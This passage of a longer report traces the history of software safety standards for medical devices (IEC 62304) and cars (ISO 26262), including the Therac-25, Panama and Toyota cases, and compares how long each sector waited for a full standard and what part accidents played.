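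In 1996, the FDA issued design controls that required companies to plan a design, review it, check it against its requirements and validate that it met users' needs, including software validation where appropriate. The controls covered devices automated with software, even those in the lowest risk category. IEC 60601-1-4, an international standard published the same year for electrical medical equipment containing programmable electronics, required a documented development process with risk management throughout. Its committee recognised that testing the finished product wasn't enough for complex equipment.

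In the United States, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) wrote a software standard, SW68, in 2001. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) then explained what the agency meant by validation. A joint group from the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) turned SW68 into IEC 62304. All 23 ISO members that voted approved it, as IEC's *Medical device software* (2006) records.

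| Clock starts at | Years to first guidance (1991) | Years to full standard (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-controlled treatment machines (about 1975) | about 16 | about 31 |
| Therac-25 in clinics (1983) | 8 | 23 |

The last column treats IEC 62304, published in 2006, as the full standard. IEC 60601-1-4 could arguably count instead, which would take ten years off the figure, but it did not grade software by class, and it covered electrical equipment rather than programs that are medical devices in their own right. IEC 62304 covers both, and regulators in the United States and Europe accept it. The 2006 date slightly understates the gap, because the committee advised countries to wait at least three years before making the standard mandatory.

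### Safety classes A, B and C

IEC 62304 sets requirements for developing and maintaining software, managing its risks, controlling its versions and resolving problems. The amount of work required depends on the software's safety class.

| Class | Worst harm if the software fails (2006 wording, simplified) | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Planning, written requirements, release, maintenance and problem handling |
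| B | Non-serious injury | All of the above, plus software architecture, checks on individual units and tests of how they work together |
| C | Death or serious injury | All of the above, plus a detailed design for each unit and stricter criteria for checking it |

The 2015 amendment added system tests for class A software, but Johner Institute, a German consultancy and training company, points out that companies still don't have to test the software's individual units or their integration. For class C, the criteria for checking a unit include the order of events, memory overflows and boundary conditions, where relevant. These criteria cover the two known Therac-25 errors.

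Compared with aviation and industrial control, the standard leaves more to the maker. It doesn't set failure rates or specify how much of the code must be covered by tests. Its annex refers readers to IEC 61508 for methods, according to Phaedrus Systems' *Testing Medical Software to meet IEC 62304 and FDA Requirements*. Makers can also divide a program into parts with different classes if they keep the parts separate enough. In an infusion pump, for example, the code that controls drug flow might be class C while separate code that stores usage statistics is class A. LDRA (2023), a company that sells testing tools, notes that too high a class wastes effort and too low a class may lead to expensive rework.

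A manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail when choosing its safety class, so it cannot justify class A by claiming, as AECL did, that a failure is almost impossible. Deciding how much credit to give for protection outside the software is harder.

Under the 2006 text, adequate hardware protection could lower the software's class by one step. Under the amendment, software is class A if the risk from its failure is acceptable after counting external protection, which may be hardware, separate software or a clinical procedure. Suppose a machine like the Therac-20 has an interlock that fails once in 100,000 demands. The maker assumes that the software fails and judges whether the remaining risk, one overdose for every 100,000 software failures, is acceptable. If it is, the software is class A under the amendment, whereas the original rule could lower it only from C to B.

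That is reasonable as long as the interlock stays. But the Therac-25 reused routines from a machine whose interlocks had hidden the routines' errors. Software that is class A in one machine could be class C in the next, so a company that removes an interlock has to classify the software again and do the work that the lower class didn't require. In slides published by Qualio, a software company, a member of the standard's committee described the amendment as "softening" the classification. Johner Institute considers the new rules a significant improvement.

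### A second edition, delayed twice

The standard has not changed since 2015, although a full draft of a second edition existed by 2019. That draft, IEC's *Health software* (2019), widened the scope from medical devices to health software in general, because people without clinical training were using such products at home. Two more drafts followed, but the project lapsed around the end of 2021. A committee member quoted in Jama Software's *Webinar Recap* attributes this to difficulty reaching consensus.

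A new attempt at a second edition reached a committee draft in 2025. The draft replaces the three classes with two levels, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and Level II combines classes B and C. The draft received just under 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that a second committee draft was due within weeks, that a final draft was unlikely before 2028 and that publication might be delayed until 2029. Meanwhile, German committee members were discussing a document that could let manufacturers keep a distinction within Level II similar to the old one between B and C.

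If that forecast is right, the revision will have taken at least ten years from the first full draft, compared with about five years from SW68 for the original standard. Experience with a technology doesn't necessarily make agreement faster, because an established standard has many users with an interest in its details.

### Recalls, Panama and infusion pumps

The best early evidence on medical software failures comes from the FDA's analysis of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998. The FDA attributed 242 of the recalls (7.7%) to software. In 192 of those (79%), a change made after the product's first release had introduced the defect.

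The FDA's 79% is far higher than the figure in HSE's study of industrial control, in which changes after commissioning caused about 21% of incidents. Part of the difference is that HSE looked at failures in individual plants, often with purpose-built systems, while the FDA counted recalls of products that a company may update many times. The 79% doesn't prove that changing software is riskier than writing it, because the FDA's figures don't include how many changes companies made without trouble. They do show that a company could assure the first version well and still miss most of the defects that later led to recalls.

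The Panama accident arose from how people used the software. The treatment-planning program at a cancer hospital in Panama City accepted data for only four of the metal blocks that shield healthy tissue. Doctors wanted more, so in August 2000 staff began entering the blocks' data in a new way. The program accepted the new entries without a warning, but for some of them it calculated a treatment time about twice the correct one. The staff did not check the times by hand, and 28 patients received overdoses.

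By the time international investigators visited in 2001, eight of the patients had died, and the investigators thought radiation had probably caused five of the deaths. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Guide* gives a later, second-hand count of 21 deaths and attributes them to a software error, omitting the change in procedure and the missing manual check. Deaths from radiation are also hard to distinguish from deaths from cancer in such patients. Still, a program that accepts an entry it cannot handle correctly has a serious design fault, even if its manual describes the proper method.

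Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids at a controlled rate, still had safety problems after IEC 62304 came out. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving them, and companies carried out 87 recalls. Many of the reports had nothing to do with software, and a report doesn't establish that the pump was at fault. But the FDA found software defects, including pumps that registered one key press as several, so a nurse who typed 10 could set a rate of 100 if the zero registered twice.

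In April 2010 the FDA launched an initiative to make infusion pumps safer. Its draft guidance asked makers for a safety case, which the agency called an assurance case. The FDA also offered to analyse their code before they applied to sell a pump.

### Did Therac-25 produce IEC 62304?

IEC 62304 is indirectly connected to disasters such as Therac-25 and Panama, though many companies, including IntuitionLabs, describe it as a response to them. Leveson and Turner report that after the Therac-25 accidents, the FDA improved its reporting system and extended its guidelines to software. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 then gave the agency authority over design, and the resulting rules created demand for a recognised way to develop medical software.

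AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), the American edition of IEC 62304, doesn't mention Therac-25 in its background, foreword or introduction. These sections explain that the committee based the standard on SW68 and added the safety classes. The only accidents they cite are "many incidents in the field" that arose from service or maintenance, including inappropriate software updates. Because of these incidents, the committee treated maintenance as no less important than development. That emphasis fits the FDA's recall figures much better than it fits the Therac-25, whose known errors were in the software before the accidents began.

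Qualio's slides attribute the first edition to "regulatory needs" and date the start of work to the early 2000s. The committee could have had Panama in mind by then, but SW68, which supplied most of the content, came out in the same year as the Panama investigation. Concern about medical software also predates the Therac-25 overdoses. American medical physicists set up a group on computers in radiotherapy in 1979, six years before the first overdose. Most likely, the Therac-25 helped to change American regulation within a few years, and regulation, recalls and international trade later led to the standard.

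In *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304*, Medical Device HQ considers it uncertain whether the standard would have prevented the accidents. The standard's class C criteria might have led AECL to look for both known errors, but a tester could still have missed a fault that appeared only when an operator typed quickly. The requirements on problem reports might have helped more. Under them, a maker must investigate each problem, advise the people affected and look for trends, and AECL had six chances to do so.

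Leveson and Turner's main engineering advice was to keep hardware interlocks when adding computer control. IEC 62304 doesn't require interlocks, but it gives makers a reason to keep them, since an interlock can lower the software's safety class. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warned that software often controlled the hardware backups engineers still used.

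## Electronics in cars from the 1970s to ISO 26262

US carmakers could replace mechanical controls with software without notifying a regulator or waiting for approval. Computers entered production cars in 1977. The first guidelines on making car software safe followed 17 years later, and the full standard, ISO 26262, was published in 2011.

### From spark timing to the throttle

According to the Transportation Research Board's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012), the first engine computer in a production car timed the sparks in the 1977 Oldsmobile Toronado. Carmakers then used computers to control the fuel mixture too, to meet emissions limits, and by the 1980s most new cars had an engine computer. A software error could stall the engine, but the driver still steered, braked and opened the throttle through mechanical and hydraulic connections.

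Anti-lock braking, which became common in the 1980s, is the earliest plausible safety role for car software. The computer briefly releases the pressure on a wheel that is about to lock, so an error could release the brakes just when the driver needs them. The system is designed to switch off if it detects a fault, leaving the ordinary brakes, but it may fail to detect an error. Airbags are another candidate, since one that goes off at the wrong moment can itself injure someone. Lampinen, in *Safety standards capture state-of-the-art, in snapshot*, places the spread of electronic restraint systems to mass-market cars in the 1990s.

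In the late 1990s, carmakers began to remove the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine. In an electronic throttle, sensors on the pedal send signals to a computer, and a motor opens the throttle. The driver can still brake, but the brakes are an independent backup only if they work well enough against an engine at high power.

| Clock starts at | Years to first guidance (1994) | Years to full standard (2011) |
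|---|---|---|
| Engine computers (1977) | 17 | 34 |
| Anti-lock brakes (1980s) | 5–14 | 22–31 |
| Airbags in mass-market cars (1990s) | 4 at most | 12–21 |
| Electronic throttles (late 1990s) | guidance came first | about 12–15 |

Choosing a later starting point can thus cut the lag before the standard by more than half. Anti-lock brakes are the best starting point for estimating how long drivers relied on software for safety without a full standard.

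### Self-certification and approval before sale

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, sets minimum performance requirements for cars but doesn't prescribe how to design or check software. Each carmaker certifies that its own cars comply, and NHTSA tests a sample afterwards. One rule from the early 1970s requires the throttle to return to idle when the driver releases the pedal, even if something in the system becomes disconnected. When electronic throttles arrived, NHTSA interpreted "disconnected" to include electrical connections.

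To order a recall, NHTSA has to show that a defect poses an unreasonable risk and has caused, or is likely to cause, a substantial number of failures. This test works better for a part that breaks visibly than for a rare software error that leaves no trace.

In the European Union, an authority must approve each type of car before the maker can sell it. The Transportation Research Board reports that makers also had to present safety analyses, usually to independent auditors. Even so, Europe had no full standard for car electronics before 2011 either. Approval before sale had pushed aviation towards early software guidance. European car approval, however, consisted of many separate tests and requirements, which makers could meet without a common method for assuring software.

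### The MISRA guidelines

The first guidance came from Britain. In the early 1990s, the government's SafeIT research programme and the car industry funded a project called the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, or MISRA. Its eight controlling members included Ford, Jaguar, Rover and the parts maker Lucas. In November 1994 they published *Development Guidelines for Vehicle Based Software*, which applied the ideas behind the future IEC 61508 to cars. Phaedrus Systems' *MISRA-Guidelines and the early history of MISRA* describes the guidelines as a bridge to that standard, intended to last about ten years.

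The guidelines graded failures by how well a driver could control the car afterwards, from "nuisance only" to "uncontrollable". They covered the whole life of the software, including subcontracting. In the foreword, a government official stressed that adoption was voluntary and argued that this had encouraged the consortium to write something useful rather than burdensome. Counting the guidelines as a full standard would halve the lag after first use, to 17 years. But they were advice, and there is little sign that the industry generally applied them outside Britain.

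MISRA C, published in 1998, spread much further. C is a programming language that allows many mistakes. For example, one equals sign stores a value and two compare values. If a programmer means to check whether the car is in first gear but types one equals sign by mistake, the program records that the car is in first gear, and the check always passes. MISRA C prohibits such constructions, and software tools can find many violations automatically. It became the usual rulebook for safety-related C programs in many industries. However, it covers only how to write code, so a program can follow every rule and still do the wrong thing.

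In November 2000, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reprinted the 1994 guidelines almost unchanged as *Road vehicles — Development guidelines for vehicle based software* (2000). This gave them a wider audience but no more force, because the reprint was a technical report, which is "entirely informative". A technical report needs only a simple majority of the committee's participating members, while an international standard needs 75% of the votes cast by national bodies.

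### From a German working group to ISO 26262

According to Ross's *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles* (2016), German carmakers took notice of IEC 61508 when it became a German standard in 2001. Ross worked for the parts maker Continental and took part in drafting ISO 26262. Talks between Germany's car industry association and its technical inspection bodies led to a working group, which sketched the first structure of a car standard in 2004 and contacted committees abroad, especially in France. The international group first met in Berlin in autumn 2005. Japan's government had also been commissioning research on car electronics since the 1990s, and JARI's *Joint research activity for ISO 26262* dates Japanese work on the new standard to 2005.

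Ross attributes the late start mainly to the fact that mechanical engineers dominated the industry. They had made cars safe without electronics, using sturdy parts and hydraulic backups such as brakes with two separate circuits.

IEC 61508 also fitted cars badly. It assumes a separate safety system, like the chemical reactor's automatic shutdown, but in a car the function itself often has to be safe. An electronic throttle, for instance, has no second throttle to take over if it fails. ISO 26262 therefore lets engineers assure the function directly.

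The committee released a draft of ISO 26262 in 2009 and published the first edition in November 2011. Its members had wanted a lean standard but ended up with ten parts and about 1,000 requirements. The first edition covered only passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms. It exempted systems already in production or development, so for years afterwards many new cars contained exempt systems. The second edition, in 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles, as well as a part on semiconductors.

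### How a hazard gets its level

ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels, from A to D (the strictest). Engineers rate three things for each hazard in each relevant driving situation. Automotive IQ's *Car safety* lists the classes, which are simplified here.

| Rating | Lowest class that counts | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1: light to moderate injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
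| Exposure | E1: very rare situation | E4: common situation |
| Controllability | C1: simple to control | C3: difficult or impossible to control |

Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where a given failure would be dangerous, and doesn't include the chance of the failure. Engineers assume the failure happens, and the resulting level determines how hard they must work to prevent it.

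Adding the three class numbers gives the level. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total requires only the company's normal quality management. Of the 36 possible combinations, one gives level D, three give C, six give B and eight give A. The other half give no level.

Suppose a throttle opens wide by itself in town as the car approaches a pedestrian crossing. Someone could die (S3), and driving in town is common (E4). Whether the driver can stop in time is harder to judge:

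- If nearly every driver would simply brake and stop, the rating is C1, the total is 8 and the throttle needs level B.
- If most drivers would manage it, the rating is C2 and the level is C.
- If many would panic or run out of space, the rating is C3 and the level is D.

A small surge while parking gets a lower rating. The situation is common (E4), but if the brakes hold the car easily (C1) and the worst likely result is a serious but survivable injury (S2), the total is 7, or level A. The same throttle can cause both hazards, so its designers have to meet the stricter level.

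A judgement about drivers can thus change the throttle's rating by two levels. Boeing's rating of MCAS depended on a similar judgement about pilots, which was wrong. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a review for NHTSA, suggests designing experiments to supply better data on exposure and controllability. It also gives the option of grading software by severity alone, as aviation does. That would remove the guesswork about drivers but put many more functions at the top level.

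### What the levels demand

The levels affect almost every stage of development. The table gives three examples from the 2011 edition.

| Level | Target for dangerous random hardware failures, per hour | Code coverage most strongly recommended in unit tests | Who assesses functional safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Every statement | No assessment required |
| B | Below 10⁻⁷ (recommended) | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision | Preferably someone other than the developer |
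| C | Below 10⁻⁷ | Both outcomes of every decision | Someone from another team |
| D | Below 10⁻⁸ | The above, plus the separate effect of every condition | Someone independent of the department responsible |

The level D coverage is the MC/DC testing that aviation requires at its own top level. The hardware target is ten times looser than aviation's figure for catastrophic failures, and there are far more cars than airliners. If a million cars each run for 400 hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour allows four such failures a year:

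1,000,000 × 400 × 10⁻⁸ = 4.

This target covers only random hardware failures that violate one safety goal, such as "the throttle must not open by itself". ISO 26262, like IEC 61508, sets no numerical target for software errors. Engineers can split a level D requirement between two parts that each meet level B, but only if the parts are sufficiently independent.

Companies must also write a safety case, which IEC 61508 did not require.

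Van Eikema Hommes identifies two weaknesses in ISO 26262's definitions. The standard defines safety as the absence of "unreasonable risk" without explaining what is unreasonable. It also limits hazards to malfunctions, or departures from what the designers intended. But two systems could each work as intended and still be dangerous together, and a sensor with no fault can be blinded by the sun. ISO 21448 now covers this sensor problem, which matters most for automated driving.

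### Why companies adopted it anyway

No government required ISO 26262, but carmakers adopted it quickly, according to Automotive IQ. One reason was product liability. Under a 1985 EU directive, a producer can avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale. In a 2009 case about airbags that had gone off without a crash, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a carmaker had to take the safety measures that the latest science and technology made possible, within reason.

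A published standard makes it easier for a court to judge whether a company used recognised methods. A company that followed ISO 26262 has records to show that it did, while one that ignored the standard has a harder case to make. Following it doesn't guarantee a successful defence, because knowledge may have advanced since the committee finished its work.

Contracts with suppliers were the other main reason. Suppliers provide most of a car's electronic systems, and a carmaker can't inspect software as it would a brake disc. The Transportation Research Board found that carmakers therefore took a strong interest in how suppliers developed their software. ISO 26262 gave both sides a common list of the documents and results a supplier should deliver. *Functional Safety*, by Druhm, Gall and Scheidhammer, who work for a German supplier, points out that the standard covers purchasing and supplier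 processes as well as engineering. Once a few large carmakers put the standard into their contracts, suppliers that wanted their business had to follow it, and using one process for every customer was cheaper.

The pressure reached companies that never dealt with a carmaker directly. McLellan (2018), in *History of ISO 26262*, reports that Arteris, which sells designs for parts of chips, trained all its staff in functional safety, including executives. Recruiters began calling as soon as the staff put their certificates online. McLellan also reports that where the first edition was ambiguous, companies tended to do too much work. A company worried about lawsuits and lost contracts has good reason to choose the stricter reading, even if vague requirements are impossible to enforce, as Fenton and Neil had feared.

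### Toyota and the missing electronic fault

In summer 2009, American news media began to report cars that accelerated by themselves, many of them Toyotas. According to Auto Remarketing's *Fed on Toyota*, the company recalled nearly 8 million vehicles in the United States because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and some pedals could stick. Both defects were mechanical, but many people suspected the electronic throttle.

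A similar controversy in the 1980s had involved the Audi 5000. Government investigators found that an electronic device in some of these cars could intermittently raise the engine's idling speed. They judged the surge too weak to explain the reported crashes, but thought it might have startled drivers into pressing the wrong pedal. Their later work led to locks that keep a car in "park" until the driver presses the brake, but not to a software standard.

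In March 2010 NHTSA asked NASA to examine Toyota's throttle. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) found 9,698 reports of unintended acceleration among about 427,000 complaints to NHTSA from 2000 to 2010, and 3,054 of those reports concerned Toyotas. Complaints generally did not rise when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle, but they did rise with publicity.

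Testing cars until one failed was impractical because failures were so rare. NASA put the typical rate at one report per 1.4 billion miles, or about 40 million hours at an average of 35 miles per hour. Showing with 99% confidence that failures were rarer than this would take about 184 million failure-free hours, or 210 years for 100 cars running day and night.

The engineers therefore looked for ways in which the design could fail. The throttle had two pedal sensors, and if one failed, the computer limited how far the throttle could open. NASA identified two hypothetical routes around the protections:

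1. Two electrical faults in the pedal sensors could imitate a driver pressing the pedal. They would have to have precise resistances and occur in the right order. One pedal from a customer's car did contain the first of these faults, caused by a tiny thread of tin that had grown between two contacts. But such faults should usually have left trouble codes, and warranty records did not show the expected pattern.
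2. A software malfunction could open the throttle while the same computer kept controlling fuel and sparks normally. NASA's team searched more than 280,000 lines of code and found no path to such a malfunction.

The team also found no way for the throttle electronics to disable the brakes. Many drivers reported that the car sped up and the brakes failed at the same moment, and for decades NHTSA had attributed such cases to drivers pressing the accelerator by mistake. A Transportation Research Board committee reviewed the investigations and considered that reasoning valid and NHTSA's decision to close the case justified.

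NASA concluded that Toyota's electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but added that a lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Ray LaHood, the Secretary of Transportation, omitted this caveat when he said there was no electronic cause, "Period," according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had worked with lawyers suing Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to check how the agencies reached their conclusions.

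### Bookout v. Toyota

In September 2007 a 2005 Toyota Camry sped off a highway exit in Oklahoma and crashed. The driver, Jean Bookout, was badly injured and the passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. By the time the case reached a jury in October 2013, the plaintiffs' experts had studied the source code for the model year that NASA had focused on.

Michael Barr, a software engineer, testified that a single corrupted bit in memory could stop a task that controlled the throttle and ran several of the protections. When engineers deliberately stopped the task in tests, the throttle could stay open. Barr also said that the main memory lacked an error-detecting feature that NASA had believed it had. Philip Koopman, a specialist in safety-critical software at Carnegie Mellon University, testified that Toyota's design and development fell short of accepted safety practice. Both judged Toyota's work against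 the MISRA guidelines, and Barr counted more than 80,000 violations of MISRA C's rules.

Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal and that nobody had shown the software fault occurring in that car. The plaintiffs replied that such a fault would leave no trace and pointed to a long skid mark as evidence of braking. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

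The verdict and NASA's findings conflict less than they seem to. NASA assessed whether electronics were a likely cause of complaints across the country, whereas the jury had to decide what more likely than not caused one crash. NASA's study also excluded Toyota's hazard-management processes, which were central to Koopman's criticism. Barr's evidence gives good reason to think that the software could fail dangerously, but it doesn't prove that the software did so in Oklahoma, and it is even weaker evidence about the thousands of other complaints.

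The Toyota crashes did not prompt ISO 26262. The German group had a structure for the standard in 2004, five years before the crashes drew publicity, and by then the international committee had been meeting for nearly four years. The Toyota cases are more likely to have affected how seriously American companies took the standard. *Automotive Software Safety Current Practice and Future Challenges Opportunities* records that SAE, the American society of automotive engineers, started a functional safety committee on 15 February 2011, a week after the government released NASA's findings. NHTSA then set up a research programme on car electronics, which commissioned Van Eikema Hommes's review. After *Bookout*, carmakers also knew that a plaintiff's expert could compare their code with a voluntary rulebook in front of a jury.

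## The lags compared and the part accidents played

Cars went longest without a full standard, but industrial control and medical devices went almost as long. Avionics had one in less than half the time. Each table entry gives the years until first guidance, then, after the slash, the years until the full standard.

| Sector | First use | First safety role | First guidance | Full standard | Lags from first use | Lags from first safety role |
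|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 1978 | 1980 | 1982 | 1992 | 4 / 14 | 2 / 12 |
| Industrial control | 1969 | 1980 | 1987 | 2000 | 18 / 31 | 7 / 20 |
| Medical devices | 1975 | 1983 | 1991 | 2006 | 16 / 31 | 8 / 23 |
| Cars | 1977 | 1985 | 1994 | 2011 | 17 / 34 | 9 / 26 |
| **Median** | | | | | **16.5 / 31** | **7.5 / 21.5** |

Several starting dates, including 1975, are approximate. The 1978 date stands for the late 1970s, and 1985 is the middle of the decade in which anti-lock brakes became common. For industry, 1980 is the earliest plausible year for a safety role. Small errors in these dates make little difference to the medians, and the median lag from first use to a standard stays at 31 years whichever sector is left out.

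The choice of start and end points matters much more. Each sector had an earlier document that could arguably count as its full standard: DO-178A (1985) in avionics, the American S84 (1996) in industry, IEC 60601-1-4 (1996) in medical devices and the MISRA guidelines (1994) in cars.

| Start of the count | End of the count | Median standard lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| First use, with navigation computers as the first avionics | Full standards, with IEC 61511 for industry | 32.5 |
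| First use | Full standards | 31 |
| First safety role | Full standards | 21.5 |
| First use | The earlier documents | 19 |
| First safety role | The earlier documents | 11 |

The same history therefore gives a typical wait of 11 years or 32, depending on how the wait is measured. The figure of 21.5 years is probably the most informative, because it covers the period when software could directly injure people and uses the same definition of a full standard for every sector. However, it is less certain than the figures counted from first use. The median would fall to 17.5 years if industry's count started in 1990, which may be a better starting date for process plants.

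The time from first guidance to full standard, which doesn't depend on the starting date, was 10 years in avionics, 13 in industry, 15 in medical devices and 17 in cars. In every sector, this was at least 65% of the time from software's first safety role to the full standard. Regulators and industry groups published some advice fairly soon after software took on a safety role, but took much longer to agree on requirements that an assessor could check. Steamboats and electrical wiring each took 16 years to go from guidance to a full standard, and factory boilers took 27. Aircraft took only one year, because Congress acted the year after the industry's voluntary code came out.

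### How long the drafting took

Committee work explains part of the delay. The drafting times below are approximate. The times for IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 are minimums, because work on both standards had already begun by the first date used.

| Document | Drafting period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178 | 1980–82 | 2 |
| DO-178A | 1983–85 | 2 |
| DO-178B | 1989–92 | 3 |
| DO-178C | 2005–11 | 6 |
| IEC 880 (nuclear) | 1980–86 | 6 |
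| IEC 61508 | 1991–2000 | 9 or more |
| IEC 61511 | 1995–2003 | 8 or more |
| IEC 62304 | 2001–06 | 5 |
| ISO 26262 | 2005–11 | 6 |

The five IEC and ISO standards took a median of about six years. Five is too few to represent the thousands of standards these bodies publish, and the starting points differ. The committee for IEC 62304, for example, began with a finished American standard. Easton (2024), in *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world*, calls IEC 61508 the culmination of more than two decades of work, which is about right counting from the European working group's guidelines of the late 1970s.

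A standard could take years to write even when it had a model to follow. IEC 61511 adapted IEC 61508 to a single industry and took at least eight years. According to Brazendale, 13 countries, including Canada and China, had agreed to take part, and the committee also had to take account of existing American and German documents.

Aviation's committees slowed as their standard grew. Elliott describes them as volunteers working by consensus, and says the meaning of "consensus" changes as the work drags on. Members approved most of DO-178C's supplement on object-oriented programming in October 2009. They were supposed to finish the whole standard at a meeting in November 2010, but the supplement on model-based development still had problems, some members were attacking the object-oriented one again, and people were already talking about a DO-178D.

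Speakers at a 2017 symposium on safety-critical systems also complained that standards take a long time to write, EEJournal reports. They blamed the number of countries and interested parties involved, and the commercial interests of the drafters' employers. A standard can be out of date by the time it is published. The second edition of ISO 26262, for example, was then in final draft and did not mention autonomous vehicles.

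In every sector, most of the wait for a full standard came before the committee that wrote it had started work. Drafting took five of the 31 years for medical devices and six of the 34 for cars, about a sixth in each case. Even if the IEC began work on IEC 61508 as early as 1987, the 13 years of drafting would be only about two-fifths of industry's lag. Starting earlier could therefore have saved more time than drafting faster.

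### Three roles for an accident

An accident can start work on a rule, speed up work already under way, or merely provide a good example for people explaining the rule afterwards. The common explanation that an accident started the work may therefore be wrong in some cases.

The Grover shoe factory explosion of 1905 led Massachusetts to set up its boiler board, a fairly clear case of an accident prompting official action.

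American drug law shows how an accident can speed up a stalled reform. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance. The law didn't require a safety test, and more than 100 people died.

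The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it.

People had recognised for years that the 1906 law was obsolete. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) lists Senate hearings on a replacement from December 1933, almost four years before the deaths. By 1937, according to Ballentine, the two sides had settled most of their arguments but Congress had stalled. Congress passed the new law in 1938. The deaths affected its content as well as its timing, because the law gained a section on new drugs to prevent similar tragedies.

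Elliott's talk on DO-178C is a good example of an accident being cited afterwards in support of a standard that already existed. It opens with the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on 4 June 1996 when its software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one and nothing handled the resulting error. Elliott presents this as the kind of failure aviation's standard is meant to avoid, but DO-178 was already 14 years old when the rocket failed, and it applies to aircraft rather than rockets. The two airliner accidents Elliott cites, from 1993 and 2001, also came after DO-178B.

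### Did accidents force the software standards?

| Full standard | When work began | Best-known accident | Likely role of the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178B | 1980 for the first version, 1989 for this one | Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | None |
| IEC 61508 | Between 1987 and 1991 | None stands out | Smaller incidents helped justify its approach |
| IEC 62304 | About 2001 | Therac-25 overdoses, 1985–87 | Indirect, through American regulation |
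| ISO 26262 | 2004 | Toyota crashes, publicised from 2009 | None in starting it, but they may have encouraged adoption |

IEC 62304 is the only one of these standards on which work began after the best-known accident in its sector, and it appeared 19 years after the last Therac-25 overdose. The overdoses had more influence on the FDA's 1991 guidance. Even so, the first guidance for medical devices came 8 years after the technology's first safety role in them, compared with 7 years in industry and 9 in cars, neither of which had had such a famous accident by then. The overdoses therefore made no visible difference to the delay, although nobody can know how long the FDA would have taken without them.

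The people who wrote the standards mostly gave reasons other than accidents. *Safety critical systems* (Bell, 2017), a personal history covering 35 years of guidelines, begins with concerns about using programmable electronics for safety functions. Elliott's list of reasons for revising DO-178B includes lessons from its use, new techniques, a wish for clearer goals and questions about commercial off-the-shelf software, but no accidents.

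IEC 61508 is harder to classify because its supporters did cite accidents. Brazendale justified the standard's management requirements with the British study of 34 incidents, and exida, a certification company, credits such studies with promoting the safety lifecycle. But Brazendale's 1995 paper describes the study as "forthcoming", when a draft of the standard had already existed for at least four years. The study can't have started work on the standard, though earlier knowledge of the incidents may have shaped its contents.

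The record here gives little support to the claim, made by some of the symposium's speakers, that committees often update standards only after something exposes a weakness. The aviation committees revised DO-178 three times without a crash to prompt them, and the second edition of ISO 26262 mainly widened the standard's scope. The case that best fits the speakers' claim is IEC 61511, whose 2016 edition added security requirements six years after Stuxnet came to light.

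Accidents with older machinery may also have shortened the wait for software guidance, an effect the table doesn't show. EEJournal describes safety engineering as emerging in the 1970s and 1980s amid spectacular accidents at nuclear and chemical plants, on railways and in the air. Governments passed safety laws and founded regulators, including Britain's HSE. When computers arrived, HSE already had staff, authority and methods, and could publish guidelines without waiting for a software disaster.

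### Research on disasters and regulation

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem. According to Carpenter and Sin, scholars commonly say that new regulation follows tragedies. In the usual account, a dramatic event stirs public opinion, and elected officials respond with new rules.

The evidence that accidents prompt regulation is mixed. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, tested whether five shocks made members of the US House of Representatives more likely to vote for related bills. The shocks were the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl nuclear accidents, the toxic waste at Love Canal, the Bhopal gas leak and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. On average, representatives became less likely to support the bills. Liberals from the Northeast were the most likely to increase their support.

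Kahn's explanation, reported in *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), is that environmentalists use the temporary advantage a disaster gives them to propose stricter bills, which moderates and conservatives then oppose. Disasters can still lead to regulation, because a bill can pass with a smaller majority, and Congress might never have voted on it without the disaster.

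Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) note in *Recalibrating risk* that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may not have led to significant regulatory change, and that the United States created its acid rain programme in 1990 without a preceding crisis. Their chapter concludes *Policy Shock*, a book of case studies on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Responses to these crises ranged from tighter standards to cosmetic measures that hid inaction. The editors wanted to know how regulation changes after a crisis, so they mostly chose crises that had led to some change. Their sample therefore can't show how often crises change regulation.

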